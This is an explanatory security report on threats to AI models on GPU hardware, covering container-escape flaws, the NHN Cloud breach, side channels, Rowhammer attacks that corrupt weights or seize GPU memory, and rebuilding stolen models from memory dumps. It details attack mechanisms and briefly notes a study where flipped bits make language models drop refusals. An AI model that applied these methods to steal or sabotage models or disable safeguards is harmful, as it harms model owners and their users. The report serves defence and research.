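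In September 2024 the cloud security company Wiz disclosed that a malicious image could exploit this combination. The Toolkit checked a file location in the image before using it, and the image could redirect that location between the two steps. This could give the container access to the host's entire file system. NVIDIA rated the flaw, listed as CVE-2024-0132 in the public catalog of security flaws, 9.0 out of 10 for severity and fixed it in version 1.16.2. The fix was incomplete, and NVIDIA closed the remaining gap, CVE-2025-23359, in version 1.17.4 in early 2025.

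Wiz found another route the same year and demonstrated it at the Pwn2Own hacking contest in Berlin in May. The Toolkit ran a helper program with administrator rights, and the helper accepted settings from the container image, so an image could make it load the attacker's code. NVIDIA fixed this flaw, CVE-2025-23266, in version 1.17.8 in July 2025 and again rated it 9.0.

To use any of these flaws, an attacker has to get their own container image running on the host. Cloud services that rent out GPU containers let customers do this. On a company's own servers, an employee might download the attacker's image from the internet and run it. Wiz took control of the host in its demonstrations but did not steal a customer's model, though little would have prevented it.

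Virtual machines limit the damage from a container escape. If a provider runs each customer's containers inside a separate virtual machine, someone who escapes from a container is still inside their own virtual machine and has to get past the hypervisor. Version 1.17.8 or later of the Toolkit fixes all three flaws, though newer flaws may require a later version. A company that manages its own hosts can look up the version number, but customers of a managed service usually have to ask for it.

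### The NHN Cloud breach

On December 6, 2026, NHN Cloud, a major cloud provider, disclosed that attackers had used NVIDIA driver flaws against its live service. The company runs South Korea's National AI Data Center in Gwangju, which serves around 200 institutions and companies, according to *Hackers Breach South Korea's National AI Data Center* (Faisal, 2026). NHN Cloud has more than 7,200 customers in all, including the Bank of Korea.

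NHN Cloud has outlined how attackers exploited flaws in NVIDIA's GPU driver to break into containers in Gwangju. It later found malware on some of its hypervisors, and records showing that some customers' virtual servers on a compromised hypervisor had communicated with outside systems. ThreatRoundup's *NVIDIA Driver Bugs Opened the Door to NHN Cloud's Hypervisor* (2026) reports that the company blocked the attackers' addresses, isolated the machines they had used, disabled the interface of a compromised management tool and revoked access rights that it believed had leaked.

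At first the company had no confirmation that personal data had leaked. *Hackers used Nvidia GPU driver exploit in NHN Cloud malware hit* (Fadilpašić, 2026) still reported on December 8 that the company said no data had been stolen. By then NHN Payco, a digital payment service in the same corporate group, had announced a leak affecting about 5.7 million users and 360,000 merchants.

| Date in 2026 (Korean time) | Event |
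|---|---|
| November 29, about 5:25 a.m. | First known intrusion attempt |
| December 5 | NHN Cloud confirms the breach; between about 2 and 6 p.m., data on Payco's members leaves |
| December 6 | NHN Cloud notifies its customers; at about 4 p.m., Payco discovers the leak |
| December 7, 9 a.m. | NHN Cloud restores programs' access to its services in all regions |
| December 8 | Payco announces the leak |

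The evidence linking the two incidents is fairly strong. Payco's notice, described in detail in *NHN클라우드 해킹에 간편결제 '페이코'도 털렸다, 악성 프로그램 공격에 570만 명 개인정보 유출* (김, 2026), does not name the operator of the infrastructure the attackers entered, but it dates the first attack to November 29, the same date as NHN Cloud's. NHN Cloud now believes the intrusion spread from Gwangju to its data center in Pangyo, near Seoul, and led to the Payco leak, according to the Korean business newspaper article *NHN클라우드 해킹에…고객사 '연쇄 경고등'* (차, 2026). Renting a server far from the GPUs evidently did not protect it from the intruders.

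How the attackers got from a container to the hypervisors remains unclear. A driver flaw could have given them direct access. KBY Technologies' *NHN Cloud Nvidia GPU Driver Breach* considers this plausible but notes that NHN Cloud has not explained the step. The compromised management tool and the leaked access rights suggest that the attackers may instead have found passwords or keys on the first machine and used them to log in to others. Updating the driver would close the direct route, but closing the indirect one would also require keeping powerful credentials off GPU hosts.

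NHN Cloud has not named the driver flaws either. NVIDIA had published five serious driver flaws on September 30, most of which could let an attacker run code and gain privileges, but ThreatRoundup says nobody has tied them to this breach. If the attackers used one of them, NHN Cloud had had sixty days to install the fix. Even a fully updated host would have been just as vulnerable if they used a flaw that NVIDIA did not yet know about. KBY Technologies adds that NHN Cloud did not connect the attack with the Container Toolkit flaws, which affect a separate program. 차 mentions that the attackers may have used ARTEX, an AI-based tool that tests a system's defenses by attacking it.

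None of the reports up to December 9 mention stolen weights or training data, or say that the attackers read GPU memory. NHN Cloud was still investigating the extent of the damage. Faisal writes that, according to the company, the content of services on the affected customer servers had been exposed, but other accounts of the same notice mention only communication with outside systems. An intruder on a compromised hypervisor could in principle read a virtual machine's main memory, including weights on their way to the GPU, so a customer that ran a model there cannot rule out that its weights were copied.

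Encryption does help in some cases, such as the Payco leak. Names, addresses, phone numbers and account numbers were encrypted when they leaked, as were some members' national identity numbers and images of identity documents. Birth dates, gender, nationality and an identifier that links a person's accounts were not encrypted, nor were some members' employers and sources of funds. The Korea Times' *Personal info of some 5.7 mil. digital wallet service users breached* (2026) reports the company's statement that the decryption keys did not leak. A payment service can keep most of its records encrypted and decrypt one when a customer needs it. This would not protect a running model, because all its weights must be decrypted while it runs.

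### Checking for exposure to software flaws

A company with its own GPU servers should first list them, the driver version on each and everyone who can start a container there. KBY Technologies recommends updating shared hosts first. Customers of a cloud provider can ask how it separates tenants from the driver and how many days it takes to install a driver fix. The provider's security budget is a poor substitute for this information. 차 reports that NHN Cloud's information security spending fell from 4.5% of revenue in 2023 to 3.01% in 2025, but revenue grew by about half, so the amount in won barely changed. The 2025 share was still higher than the 2.61% and 1.66% at its two main Korean rivals.

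Updates cannot fix unknown flaws, so a company also needs a way to detect intruders. In *GPU 뚫리면 고객사 서버까지…AI데이터센터 해킹 통로 곳곳에* (한, 2026), Hong Jun-ho, a professor of security at Sungshin Women's University, advises data centers to watch for unusual GPU use, changes in administrators' rights, unauthorized computing jobs and outbound data transfers. Outbound transfers are the most direct sign that someone is stealing a model. Data on Payco's members leaked over about four hours. In the same time, an intruder could copy out a 14 GB model at less than 8 megabits per second, which is slower than many home internet connections and easy to overlook on a busy server. A 1 TB model would require more than 550 megabits per second, which should stand out.

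Limiting where GPU servers can send data is therefore more useful than an alarm triggered only by large transfers. A server that answers customers' questions needs to reach only a few known systems, so the company can block everything else. KBY Technologies warns that a careless block can stop the server from looking up internet addresses, so administrators should test the rules before relying on them.

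NHN Cloud gave its customers two internet addresses linked to the attack and asked them to search their records back to November 29. KBY Technologies treats a match as a reason to investigate, while ThreatRoundup advises customers to assume that any passwords and keys on the matching server have been stolen. The stricter advice seems better for a single server, because replacing its keys is a small burden compared with the harm an intruder could do with a working one. Finding no matches is only weak evidence that a server is safe, since the attackers may have used other addresses too.

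### Side channels: the model's design

Someone who cannot get into the machine may still be able to infer how many layers a model has, and their kinds and sizes, from the GPU's timing and power use. A GPU takes longer to process a large layer than a small one, and its power draw varies with the kind of calculation. Recovering the weights is far harder because a 7-billion-parameter model has 7 billion of them, while a description of its design fits on a page.

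Many companies use open models, whose developers publish the design, so a rival who learns that a contract-review service runs on a 32-layer model from a well-known family gains almost nothing. A frontier laboratory has more to lose, because its design reflects the results of expensive experiments. The design can also be an intruder's first step towards copying a model, since raw numbers from memory are useless without knowing how they fit together.

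Another tenant on the same GPU can sometimes learn a model's design without physical access. In 2018, Naghibijouybari and colleagues showed in *Rendered Insecure* that one program could infer the size of a neural network layer in another by reading the GPU's performance counters, which developers use to diagnose slow software. NVIDIA responded by letting administrators block other users from reading these counters. A company that shares a GPU can check whether an ordinary account in its container can still read them. Even with the counters blocked, another tenant can measure how much its own work slows down when its neighbor is busy, and only using a card with no other tenants removes that signal completely.

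### Side channels: the weights

Researchers have mostly relied on physical access to recover actual weights. *BarraCUDA* (Horváth et al., USENIX Security 2025) extracts neural network weights from NVIDIA Jetson devices, small computers with a built-in GPU that manufacturers put into robots, cameras and other products. The attacker holds a probe close to the chip and records its electromagnetic emissions while the network processes inputs that the attacker knows.

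Correlation analysis works because a chip's emissions depend slightly on the numbers it handles. Suppose the chip multiplies a known input by a secret weight. For each possible value of the weight, the attacker calculates the product for thousands of different inputs and predicts how strong the emission should be each time, for instance from the number of 1s in the binary result. Only the correct value gives predictions that rise and fall with the recorded emissions. A weight stored in one byte has 256 possible values, so the search itself is quick.

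Most of the effort goes into separating this faint signal from everything else the chip is doing. The number of recordings needed is roughly proportional to the inverse square of the correlation between prediction and signal, so a correlation ten times weaker takes a hundred times as many recordings. The attacker also has to work through the layers in order, because each layer's inputs are the previous layer's outputs, and mistakes in the first layer's weights spoil the predictions for all later layers.

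These limits are tighter on larger chips. In 2026 researchers extended electromagnetic measurements to the RTX 4090, a desktop graphics card that some cheaper cloud services also rent out. It has 16,384 arithmetic cores, compared with 128 in the original Jetson Nano. If the other cores' activity acts as random noise, isolating one core's multiplication would take roughly 128 times as many recordings as on the Nano. A larger chip does much less to hide the model's design, because the order and size of the layers affect all the cores together. A strong electromagnetic signal from such a card therefore does not prove that an attacker could recover the model's weights.

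*DeepSteal*, a 2022 paper by Rakin and colleagues, describes an attack that stole weights from a server's main memory without physical access. The attack used Rowhammer, which can corrupt data by flipping bits, to read data instead. Whether Rowhammer flips a bit depends partly on the bits stored next to it. The attacker therefore flipped bits in their own program's memory, next to the victim's, and inferred the victim's bits from the pattern of flips. The attacker had to run a program on the same server and get its data placed beside the weights.

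Rakin and colleagues tested this on small image-recognition networks and recovered only part of each weight, prioritizing the bits that affect its value most. They then trained a substitute network whose weights were kept consistent with the recovered bits. The substitute correctly classified more than 90% of the test images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten categories. The experiment used the memory of ordinary processors, not GPUs, and models hundreds of times smaller than today's language models.

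Such a method scales badly because its cost grows with every bit. The table assumes a constant speed of 1,000 bits per second, chosen only for comparison:

| Target | Bits to recover | Time at 1,000 bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Image model with 11 million 1-byte weights | 88 million | 1 day |
| Language model with 7 billion 2-byte weights | 112 billion | 3.5 years |
| Language model with 1 trillion 1-byte weights | 8 trillion | About 250 years |

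Few services leave the same weights in the same place for even a month, and each restart may force the attacker to locate them again. If the attacker reads 99% of bits correctly, about 15% of 2-byte weights contain at least one mistake, or about a billion weights in the 7-billion-parameter model. Many of these errors would hardly change the weight's value, but others would make it thousands of times too large. Training a substitute around the reliable bits, as Rakin and colleagues did, is much more expensive for a large language model, and distillation would probably be cheaper.

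Fine-tuned models can be an exception. Many companies leave a public model's weights unchanged and train a small add-on, called an adapter, that adjusts its behavior. For the 7-billion-parameter model with 32 layers and a hidden dimension of 4,096, a common small adapter has about 4.2 million weights, or 67 million bits. At the assumed speed, an attacker who knew where to look would need 19 hours to read it. Nobody appears to have demonstrated this on a data-center GPU, but the size of the underlying model may not protect a company whose whole investment is in an adapter.

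Exposure to physical side channels depends mostly on who can get close to the hardware. In a guarded data center, only a few of the provider's staff and contractors can. A company that ships its model inside a camera or robot has to assume that a competitor can buy one, open it and measure it for months. The company can keep its most valuable model on its own servers and ship a weaker one, or accept that a determined buyer may eventually extract the weights.

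## How flipped bits damage a model or open another user's memory

The methods described so far mostly copy data without changing the victim's memory. Rowhammer can also change that memory by flipping bits in rows the attacker has no right to access. Flipping a bit in a model's weights can sabotage the model by ruining its answers. If the flipped bit is in a page table, the attacker can gain access to other users' memory and steal anything on the card. A company can detect sabotage by testing its model, but testing won't reveal theft because a copied model still works normally.

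### How Rowhammer changes a bit

To read from a row, the memory chip first activates it by connecting all the row's cells to a buffer, sensing their charges and writing them back. Each activation slightly disturbs the cells in nearby rows, and some of their charge leaks. The regular refresh normally restores the charge long before a bit changes. But if a program activates one row often enough between two refreshes, the charge in a weak cell nearby can change so much that a 1 reads as a 0, or a 0 as a 1. The next refresh then renews the wrong value, which stays until a program writes to that location again.

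Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, were the first to flip bits this way on a separate graphics card, an NVIDIA RTX A6000 with 48 GB of GDDR6. The card refreshed each row about every 23 milliseconds, and its weakest cell flipped after about 12,300 activations of a nearby row, so a program must activate that row about once every 1.9 microseconds to flip the cell before it is refreshed. An ordinary program can reach this rate because a single access to GPU memory takes about 0.3 microseconds and a GPU can have many accesses under way at once. The memory chips have a defense that tracks the most heavily used rows and refreshes their neighbors early, but the researchers bypassed it.

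Page tables do not prevent any of this, because the attacker's program accesses only its own addresses, while the bits flip in neighboring rows.

An attacker can flip only the bits stored in weak cells. These cells result from small manufacturing differences, so their locations vary from card to card, and each cell usually flips in one direction only. The attacker has to search the card for weak cells and then get the victim's data into one of them. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar searched four of the card's memory banks, which are blocks that operate separately, for 30 hours each. They found eight weak cells, with at least one in each bank. The same search found none on an A100, which has HBM, or on a laptop RTX 3080, which has GDDR6.

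Eight flips on one card did not show how common the problem was. In *GDDRHammer*, Hu, Brown and colleagues tested 25 cards for six hours each with a more effective method. Bits flipped on 16 of 17 RTX A6000 cards and on none of eight cards from the next generation, the RTX 6000 Ada. The vulnerable cards averaged 1,032 flips per gigabyte of memory tested, ranging from 233 to 4,051, which suggests tens of thousands of weak cells on a typical 48 GB card. On the same 16 cards, the older method produced 44 flips per gigabyte, so the new method found about 23 times as many. The paper reports a 64-fold increase over earlier work, but that figure compares different cards.

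### Sabotage: one wrong weight

How much harm a flip does depends on which bit of a weight it hits. Many models store each weight as a 16-bit floating-point number, with one bit for the sign, five for the exponent and ten for the fraction. For nearly all weights, the value is

± (1 + fraction) × 2^(exponent − 15).

The number 0.0625 is 2⁻⁴, so its stored exponent is 11, or 01011 in binary. The top exponent bit is worth 16. If it flips from 0 to 1, the exponent becomes 27, and the value becomes 2¹², or 4,096. Flips elsewhere in the same number do far less:

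| Bit that flips | 0.0625 becomes | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest fraction bit | 0.06256 | 0.1% larger |
| A middle fraction bit (worth 1/16) | 0.0664 | 6% larger |
| Lowest exponent bit | 0.03125 | Half as large |
| Sign bit | −0.0625 | Same size, opposite sign |
| Top exponent bit | 4,096 | 65,536 times larger |

Almost all the weights in a typical model lie between −2 and 2, so their top exponent bit is 0. To flip that bit, the attacker needs a memory cell that changes from 0 to 1, as most weak cells do. Six of the eight weak cells in *GPUHammer* flipped that way, as did 347 of the 379 that Hu and colleagues found in four banks of one card.

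Lin, Qu and Saileshwar tried this on five well-known image classifiers. The attacker's program and the victim's took turns on the A6000, as they would under time-slicing. In each attempt, a different, randomly chosen weight lay on the weak cell. With the best-placed cell, ResNet50's accuracy fell from 80.26% to 0.08%, and that of the other four fell to 0.1% or less. The test pictures belong to 1,000 categories, so random guessing would also get about 0.1% right.

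These are the worst results from 50 attempts per model, which took about half an hour. The models had lost a fifth of their accuracy on average after two attempts, and more than 99% after eight. Two other weak cells held fraction bits, and flipping those bits changed no model's accuracy by even 0.1 percentage points after 50 attempts.

One corrupted weight can damage a model because a neural network adds up many products of weights and inputs. If one weight is 4,096 and the rest are well below 1, its product dominates the sum. The later layers then receive much the same distorted signal whatever picture the model is given.

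The risk also depends on the number format. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar did little damage to models with 4-byte weights, but only because none of the few weak cells they found fell on the top exponent bit. They expect a longer search to find one that does. Many language models use bfloat16, a 2-byte format with eight exponent bits, in which flipping the top exponent bit turns 0.0625 into about 2 × 10³⁷. A weight stored as an 8-bit integer is safer because one flip can move it by at most half its range, though models with 8-bit weights usually keep some scaling factors in floating point.

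None of the five models in the experiment was a language model. A flipped bit changes a language model's weights in the same way, but a model with billions of weights may tolerate some large errors, and the experiment does not show how often a single random flip would ruin one. Chosen flips could do subtler damage. Lin, Yan and colleagues cite *PrisonBreak*, a study of how flipping at most 25 selected bits can make language models answer requests they should refuse. A test that measures only accuracy could miss such a change.

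### How the damage would show in service

A damaged model keeps running, and the classifiers in the experiment still returned an answer for every picture. A monitor that checks only whether and how fast the server responds would therefore miss the damage. The first sign would probably be a sudden drop in quality with no change to the software. A classifier might put most inputs in the same category, and a language model might repeat itself or produce nonsense. The same flip turns weights between 1 and 2 into infinity or an invalid number, so "inf" or "NaN" (not a number) may also appear in the logs.

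If the company runs copies of the model on several cards, only the requests that reach the damaged card go wrong. Customers would report failures that disappear when they try again. The company can find the damaged copy by sending the same request to every copy.

A regular test with known answers would catch this kind of damage quickly. Twenty stored pictures that the undamaged model classifies correctly are enough, because a model reduced to guessing would almost certainly get at least nineteen wrong. Suppose a service reviews 100 contracts an hour, split evenly across four cards, and one card's copy of the model is damaged. If nobody notices for a day, the service gets 600 reviews wrong. If it tests each copy every ten minutes and removes any that fail, it gets about four wrong. Smaller losses of accuracy are harder to spot and would need more test cases.

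Reloading the weights repairs the model, because the file on disk is unaffected. The company should first save a copy of the damaged weights and compare it with the file to see which bits changed. One changed bit does not prove an attack, because faulty chips and background radiation also flip bits. Repeated damage on one card while strangers share it is much more suspicious. A flip during training can do more lasting harm, because the software regularly saves the weights and may save the wrong value too.

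### From one flipped bit to the whole card

The same kind of flip can enable theft if it occurs in a page table, where each entry holds the number of a physical page. On a card with only sixteen pages, each page number would take four bits. If the attacker's entry holds page 5 (0101) and the first bit flips, the entry then holds page 13 (1101). The attacker's program uses the same address as before, and the GPU correctly follows the changed entry to page 13. If that page belongs to another tenant, the attacker can read it and may be able to change it.

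One such page is a small gain, since a 48 GB card has about 24,000 pages of the usual 2 MB. The attack becomes serious if page 13 happens to hold one of the attacker's own page tables, because the attacker's program can then write to that table as if it were ordinary data. It can point the table at page 0 and read that page, then at page 1, and so on through the whole card. This takes no further flips, and the GPU accepts every access because the table now permits it. The table also controls write permission, so the attacker can change anything on the card as well as read it.

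The driver normally keeps page tables away from users' data, but three research teams independently found ways to place a table on a weak memory cell. They published their attacks in 2026 as *GPUBreach*, *GDDRHammer* and *GeForge*.

### Stolen keys and altered code

In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues attacked an RTX A6000. They spent about 21 hours searching six memory banks and found 34 weak cells, nine of them in positions that suited the attack. Once they had chosen a cell, their program took 17 seconds on average to gain access to all of the GPU's memory.

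They then tested whether this access was fast enough to steal something short-lived. The victim used cuPQC, NVIDIA's library for encryption meant to withstand quantum computers, to agree on a secret key with another party. Each private key stayed in GPU memory for only about 0.6 milliseconds, whereas copying the whole memory takes more than ten seconds. The attacker therefore worked out in advance which few pages might hold the key and read only those. This recovered the complete private key in 44 of 1,000 runs, or 4.4%. (The paper also gives a success rate of 44%, but for one step in gaining access to the memory.)

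If each key exchange gives the attacker an independent 4.4% chance of getting the key, the attacker is more likely than not to have at least one key after sixteen exchanges. A key for a single connection exposes that connection, while a long-lived key may expose many. Clearing the memory after each exchange did not help, because the attacker read the key while it was in use. Weights are a much easier target because they stay in memory for as long as the model runs. Lin, Yan and colleagues also copied the weights of a running language model.

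The attacker could change memory too, and used this for a second kind of sabotage. The GPU's memory holds program code as well as data, including NVIDIA's cuBLAS library, which does the matrix arithmetic for many AI models. Lin, Yan and colleagues changed one instruction in cuBLAS and left the weights alone. They chose the instruction by testing on AlexNet, the oldest of the five classifiers from the earlier experiment, but the change ruined all five:

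| Classifier | Normal accuracy | After one flip in a weight | After one change to library code |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.7% | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| VGG16 | 72.2% | 0.08% | 0.10% |
| ResNet50 | 80.3% | 0.08% | 0.10% |
| DenseNet161 | 77.2% | 0.08% | 0.10% |
| InceptionV3 | 69.9% | 0.04% | 0.10% |

The models' response times changed by less than 7%, so a speed monitor would probably not have raised an alarm. Comparing the weights with the original file would not have revealed the attack either, because the weights were correct. Lin, Yan and colleagues call the attack stealthy for these reasons. Users also cannot normally inspect code in GPU memory. But a model that gets 999 answers in 1,000 wrong would immediately fail the test with twenty known pictures. If its weights still match the file, the operator should restart the whole program to load fresh library code.

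To prepare the code change, the attacker also had to know which versions of cuBLAS and PyTorch the victim ran, and then spent just under two hours looking for the right instruction. Over 24 hours, 1,000 random tries among more than 5,000 candidates had found none that worked on every model.

### Control of the host

An attacker who controls the GPU's page tables can also try to reach the server's main memory by changing the page-table entries that record whether a page is on the card or in the server. If the IOMMU is off, the GPU can then reach any of the server's memory, but if it is on, the GPU can reach only the parts that the driver has set aside for it.

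Lin, Yan and colleagues got past the IOMMU while it was on and working as designed. The GPU wrote only to the part of host memory it was allowed to use, but it also exchanges messages with the driver there. The driver used many of the values in these messages without checking them. By changing the messages, the attacker made the driver overwrite other host memory and gave an ordinary program root privileges (full administrative control).

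On a shared server, root control exposes as much as a serious driver flaw does. The attack also threatens single-user workstations, where a malicious program run without administrator rights, such as a downloaded AI tool, could take over the machine through its graphics card. *GPU Memory Exploits*, the joint website of the *GDDRHammer* and *GeForge* teams, warns that antivirus software is unlikely to catch such an attack because it happens on the GPU, at the hardware level.

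The takeover required the attacker to already know where the operating system keeps certain data. The team did not demonstrate how to find this out, but other researchers have shown how to do it through side channels. The takeover also left the GPU unusable until someone reset it, which might prompt an alert administrator to investigate.

This last stage does not depend on the A6000. Lin, Yan and colleagues repeated it on a laptop RTX 3080 and on an L4, a server card. They simulated the flips because they had seen no real ones on either GPU. The driver's weakness was therefore present on both machines, but an attacker would still need another way to gain control of the GPU's memory. The newest driver they tested was version 580.95.05. A company with a later version should ask NVIDIA whether its driver now checks these messages.

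The team reported the attack to NVIDIA on November 11, 2025, and later to Google, Amazon and Microsoft. NVIDIA replied that it might update its security notice on Rowhammer, and Google paid a $600 reward.

### How GDDRHammer and GeForge compare

Hu and colleagues achieved the same result as *GPUBreach* by altering a page table on an RTX A6000. Over 100 trials, their program took an average of 63.2 seconds to flip the bit and gain access to any location in the host's memory. In the demonstration, another program stored a secret in main memory and printed its location, and the attacker's program then read and changed the secret. A real attacker would first have to find where the secret was stored.

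In *GeForge*, Wan, Guo and colleagues altered the directory one level higher, which the GPU uses to find a program's page tables. A flip there can make the GPU use a false page table that the attacker has written. This gives the attacker the same control over GPU memory, and the team then gained root privileges on the host. Their slides list access to host memory only for machines without the IOMMU.

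| | GPUBreach | GDDRHammer | GeForge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards on which bits flipped | RTX A6000 | RTX A6000 (16 of 17 cards) | RTX 3060 and RTX A6000 |
| Record altered | Page table | Page table | Directory of page tables |
| Access to GPU memory | All, read and write | All, read and write | All, read and write |
| Result on the host | Root control | All memory, read and write | All memory, read and write; root control |
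| IOMMU setting for the host result | On | Default settings; evidently off | Off |

Hu and colleagues describe the machine in the *GDDRHammer* entry as having default settings and do not name the IOMMU among them. But if a GPU can reach all of the host's memory, the IOMMU is not restricting it. Schneier (2026), in *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips*, relays a report that only the third attack, *GPUBreach*, works with the IOMMU on. The Hacker News (2026) states that the IOMMU must be off for *GeForge* but does not say so for the other attacks. Tom's Hardware writes that *GeForge* works "even when IOMMU is disabled", which wrongly implies that disabling it makes the attack harder.

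For protecting a model, the first rows of the table matter more than the last. All three attacks give access to the GPU's entire memory, including the model's weights. Switching on the IOMMU protects the host against two of the three but leaves a tenant's model on the same card just as exposed.

*GeForge* is the source of the often-cited figure of 1,171 bit flips on an RTX 3060. Wan and colleagues' slides report over 1,100 flips on that card, and Schneier and Tom's Hardware both attribute the exact figure to *GeForge*, along with 202 flips on an RTX A6000. Some news reports and summaries wrongly credit the 1,171 flips to *GPUHammer*, in which Lin, Qu and Saileshwar found eight flips in total and did not test an RTX 3060. The mistake matters to anyone assessing a particular card, because the RTX 3060 is a consumer desktop card. Its result shows that the problem extends beyond workstation cards,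 but it does not mean that an A6000 in the cloud has 1,171 weak cells.

A higher count also doesn't make a card proportionally more dangerous. An attacker needs only one flip in the right position, and the count mainly determines how long it takes to find. Hu and colleagues found 4.65 flips an hour on the average vulnerable card, and 9.2% of the flips they observed were suitable for the attack, so finding a usable flip takes about 2.3 hours. If the same share holds for every card, it would take about half an hour on their most vulnerable card and nine hours on the most resistant of the 16.

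### What the attacker needs

The attacker must already be able to run code on the victim's GPU. In a cloud, that usually means renting a share of it. On a company's own server, the code could come from an employee, an intruder with an ordinary account or a malicious download. None of these attacks works over the internet against a server that only answers prompts, because its users cannot run their own GPU programs.

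The attacker also has to stay on that card or get back to it, because the weak cells found on one card are of no use on another. Someone who rents a share of an A6000 for a day has plenty of time for the search, but has to start again if the provider moves them to a different card. The search keeps the memory busy for hours, as many legitimate AI jobs do, so a provider may see nothing unusual.

So far the evidence covers few kinds of hardware. *GPUBreach* and *GDDRHammer* carried out their complete attacks on one GPU model, the RTX A6000, and *GeForge* added the RTX 3060. Both models use GDDR6 and belong to NVIDIA's Ampere generation. The joint website says that neither team's attack currently works on the A100 or H100, the data-center cards with HBM. But according to Lin, Yan and colleagues, NVIDIA's notice indicates that GPUs from the Ampere, Ada, Hopper and Blackwell generations may be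 affected. A failed search of a few cards cannot rule that out, because a better method may succeed where an older one found nothing, as happened on the A6000.

*GPUHammer*, *GPUBreach* and *GDDRHammer* all assume error correction (ECC) is off, as it is by default on many GDDR6 cards. *GPUThor*, a September 2026 paper by Lin, Qu and colleagues, has since extended Rowhammer to GPUs with ECC on.

The risk to the invented contract-review company also depends on whether it shares its GPU. If it rents a whole card attached to its own virtual machine, no stranger's program runs on that card during the rental. The driver also runs inside the virtual machine, so a customer who attacks it should gain control only of a machine they already control. The company would be exposed if it ran its model on a time-sliced A6000 with ECC off and strangers on the same card. The model fits easily on that card,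 and another tenant who found one usable weak cell could read all of it.

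## Turning a memory dump into a usable model or dataset

Someone who can read all of a GPU's memory can make a memory dump, a raw copy of its contents. The dump is a long run of unlabeled bytes, including weights, cached context, program code and remains of earlier work. To get a working model, a thief has to find the weights, put them in order and supply whatever the model needs that GPU memory doesn't hold. This is fairly easy if the victim fine-tuned a public model and much harder if the design is private. Training data is a separate problem, because each piece stays in memory only briefly.

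### Identifying the model

In an appendix to *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues tried the first step on a victim's language model that was kept running on the GPU they had broken into. They used four families of open models with about 7 billion parameters. They fingerprinted the original model in each family by calculating three statistics for each layer: the average of the weights, their spread and the share that are zero. They then copied the victim's weights, about 16 GB, in roughly 1.5 minutes and spent about 15 minutes calculating the same statistics and comparing them with the fingerprints. The comparison produces a score, where 1 means the same pattern and a value near 0 means no resemblance.

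| Model in the dump | Score against Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Mistral | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, chat version | 0.99 | −0.20 | −0.05 | 0.29 |
| Llama 3, instruction-tuned | 0.06 | 1.00 | 0.07 | −0.02 |
| Mistral, instruction-tuned | 0.94 | −0.18 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| Gemma, instruction-tuned | −0.03 | −0.16 | −0.04 | 0.97 |

All eleven models they tested, including the four originals, scored highest against their own family. The paper's text puts the similarity within a family above 0.99, but the instruction-tuned Gemma reached only 0.97. All three Mistral versions also scored 0.94 against Llama 2, so a thief without a Mistral fingerprint would have confidently misidentified them as Llama 2. Llama 2 dumps scored −0.05 against Mistral, so the result depends heavily on which model supplies the fingerprint.

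Lin, Yan and colleagues identified models by name but left rebuilding a working model to future research. Anyone can download the models they identified. The name is still useful to a thief who has copied a company's private fine-tuned version, because the thief can use it to find most of the missing information.

### What the dump lacks

The thief has to know the number format to read the weights. The two bytes that mean 0.0625 in bfloat16 mean 1.375 in float16, the other common 16-bit format. Finding the right format by trial and error takes little effort, since the wrong one gives implausible values for nearly all the weights.

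Finding the boundaries and order of the matrices is harder. In the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, each layer has four attention matrices of the same size, so a thief cannot tell them apart by size alone. The model's 32 layers could be arranged in about 2.6 × 10³⁵ different orders. But serving software usually loads the layers one after another into large unbroken regions of memory, so their order in memory is a good guide to their order in the model.

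Some of the design can't be read from the weights. A matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers looks the same whether the model divides it among 32 attention heads or 64. The tokenizer, which turns text into numbered tokens and back, normally runs on the host's processor and uses the host's memory. Without it, the model's answer is a list of numbers. The size of the model's first matrix does show how many tokens the vocabulary has (32,000 for Llama 2, about 128,000 for Llama 3), which narrows down which public tokenizer the model might use.

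If the model spans several GPUs, the thief also needs a dump from each one. Operators often split every matrix across the cards, so one missing card leaves a gap in every layer. An intruder who controls the host can read every card in that server, but the largest models may span several servers.

### Attempts to rebuild a model

Oygenblik, Yagemann and colleagues (2024), in *AI Psychiatry*, rebuilt 30 models from memory dumps and got all of them running with their original accuracy. They wanted to help investigators, for example after a crash involving a self-driving car whose model keeps learning on the road. Recovery took up to six hours per model. However, they had copies of the server's main memory as well as the GPU's, and they consider it impossible to tell where a matrix starts and ends in GPU memory without the records in main memory. Their largest model also had only 94 million parameters.

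A thief who already knows the model's design can rebuild the model with less information. The *CloakLM* experiments used only a GPU dump, the design and one input with its correct output. The researchers grouped neighboring pages of memory into segments and tried different orders until the model gave the known output. With vLLM's default settings, this worked for models of up to 11 GB and took about eight hours. The largest had 16 Llama layers, half the number in the full 8-billion-parameter model.

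*CloakLM* itself is a defense that scatters the weights across memory in random order, in 2 MB pages. With this defense on, the researchers could not rebuild even a 64 MB model in the same time. A model of that size fills 32 pages, which again gives 2.6 × 10³⁵ possible orders. The shuffling takes about 1.5 seconds per GPU when the model starts and does not measurably slow the model's answers. But it protects only against attackers who cannot see the page tables. *GPUBreach* lets an attacker read the whole card, including the page tables, so shuffling would not stop it.

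Running a customized model usually takes more than its weights and a known design, because developers often add their own code. In *Achieving Zen*, Oygenblik, Dermendzhiev and colleagues (2026) worked with seven base models and 14 customized ones, including the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, which they treated as a customized Llama 2. For 13 of the 14, the weights and layer structure alone were not enough to run the model. One of these was an image-recognition model for drones. It had 9.3 million weights, and 342 of the 59,054 program functions in the machine's memory belonged to it. The researchers picked out the relevant code, found the most similar public model in their library and added the differences to a working copy of it. All 21 models ran again and performed essentially as before.

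They used an image of the whole system's memory because the code they needed was in the server's main memory. A thief who can read only the GPU would have to write that code. For a private model, control of the host is therefore much more useful to a thief than a dump of the GPU's memory.

### Why a public base model helps

In *Decepticon*, Al Rafi, Feng and colleagues (2023) compared 70 base models with 170 fine-tuned ones. Fine-tuned weights were at least 20 times closer to their own base model's weights than to any other's. Almost half of the fine-tuned weights had changed by less than 0.002, while each model's weights spanned a range of at least 1.74.

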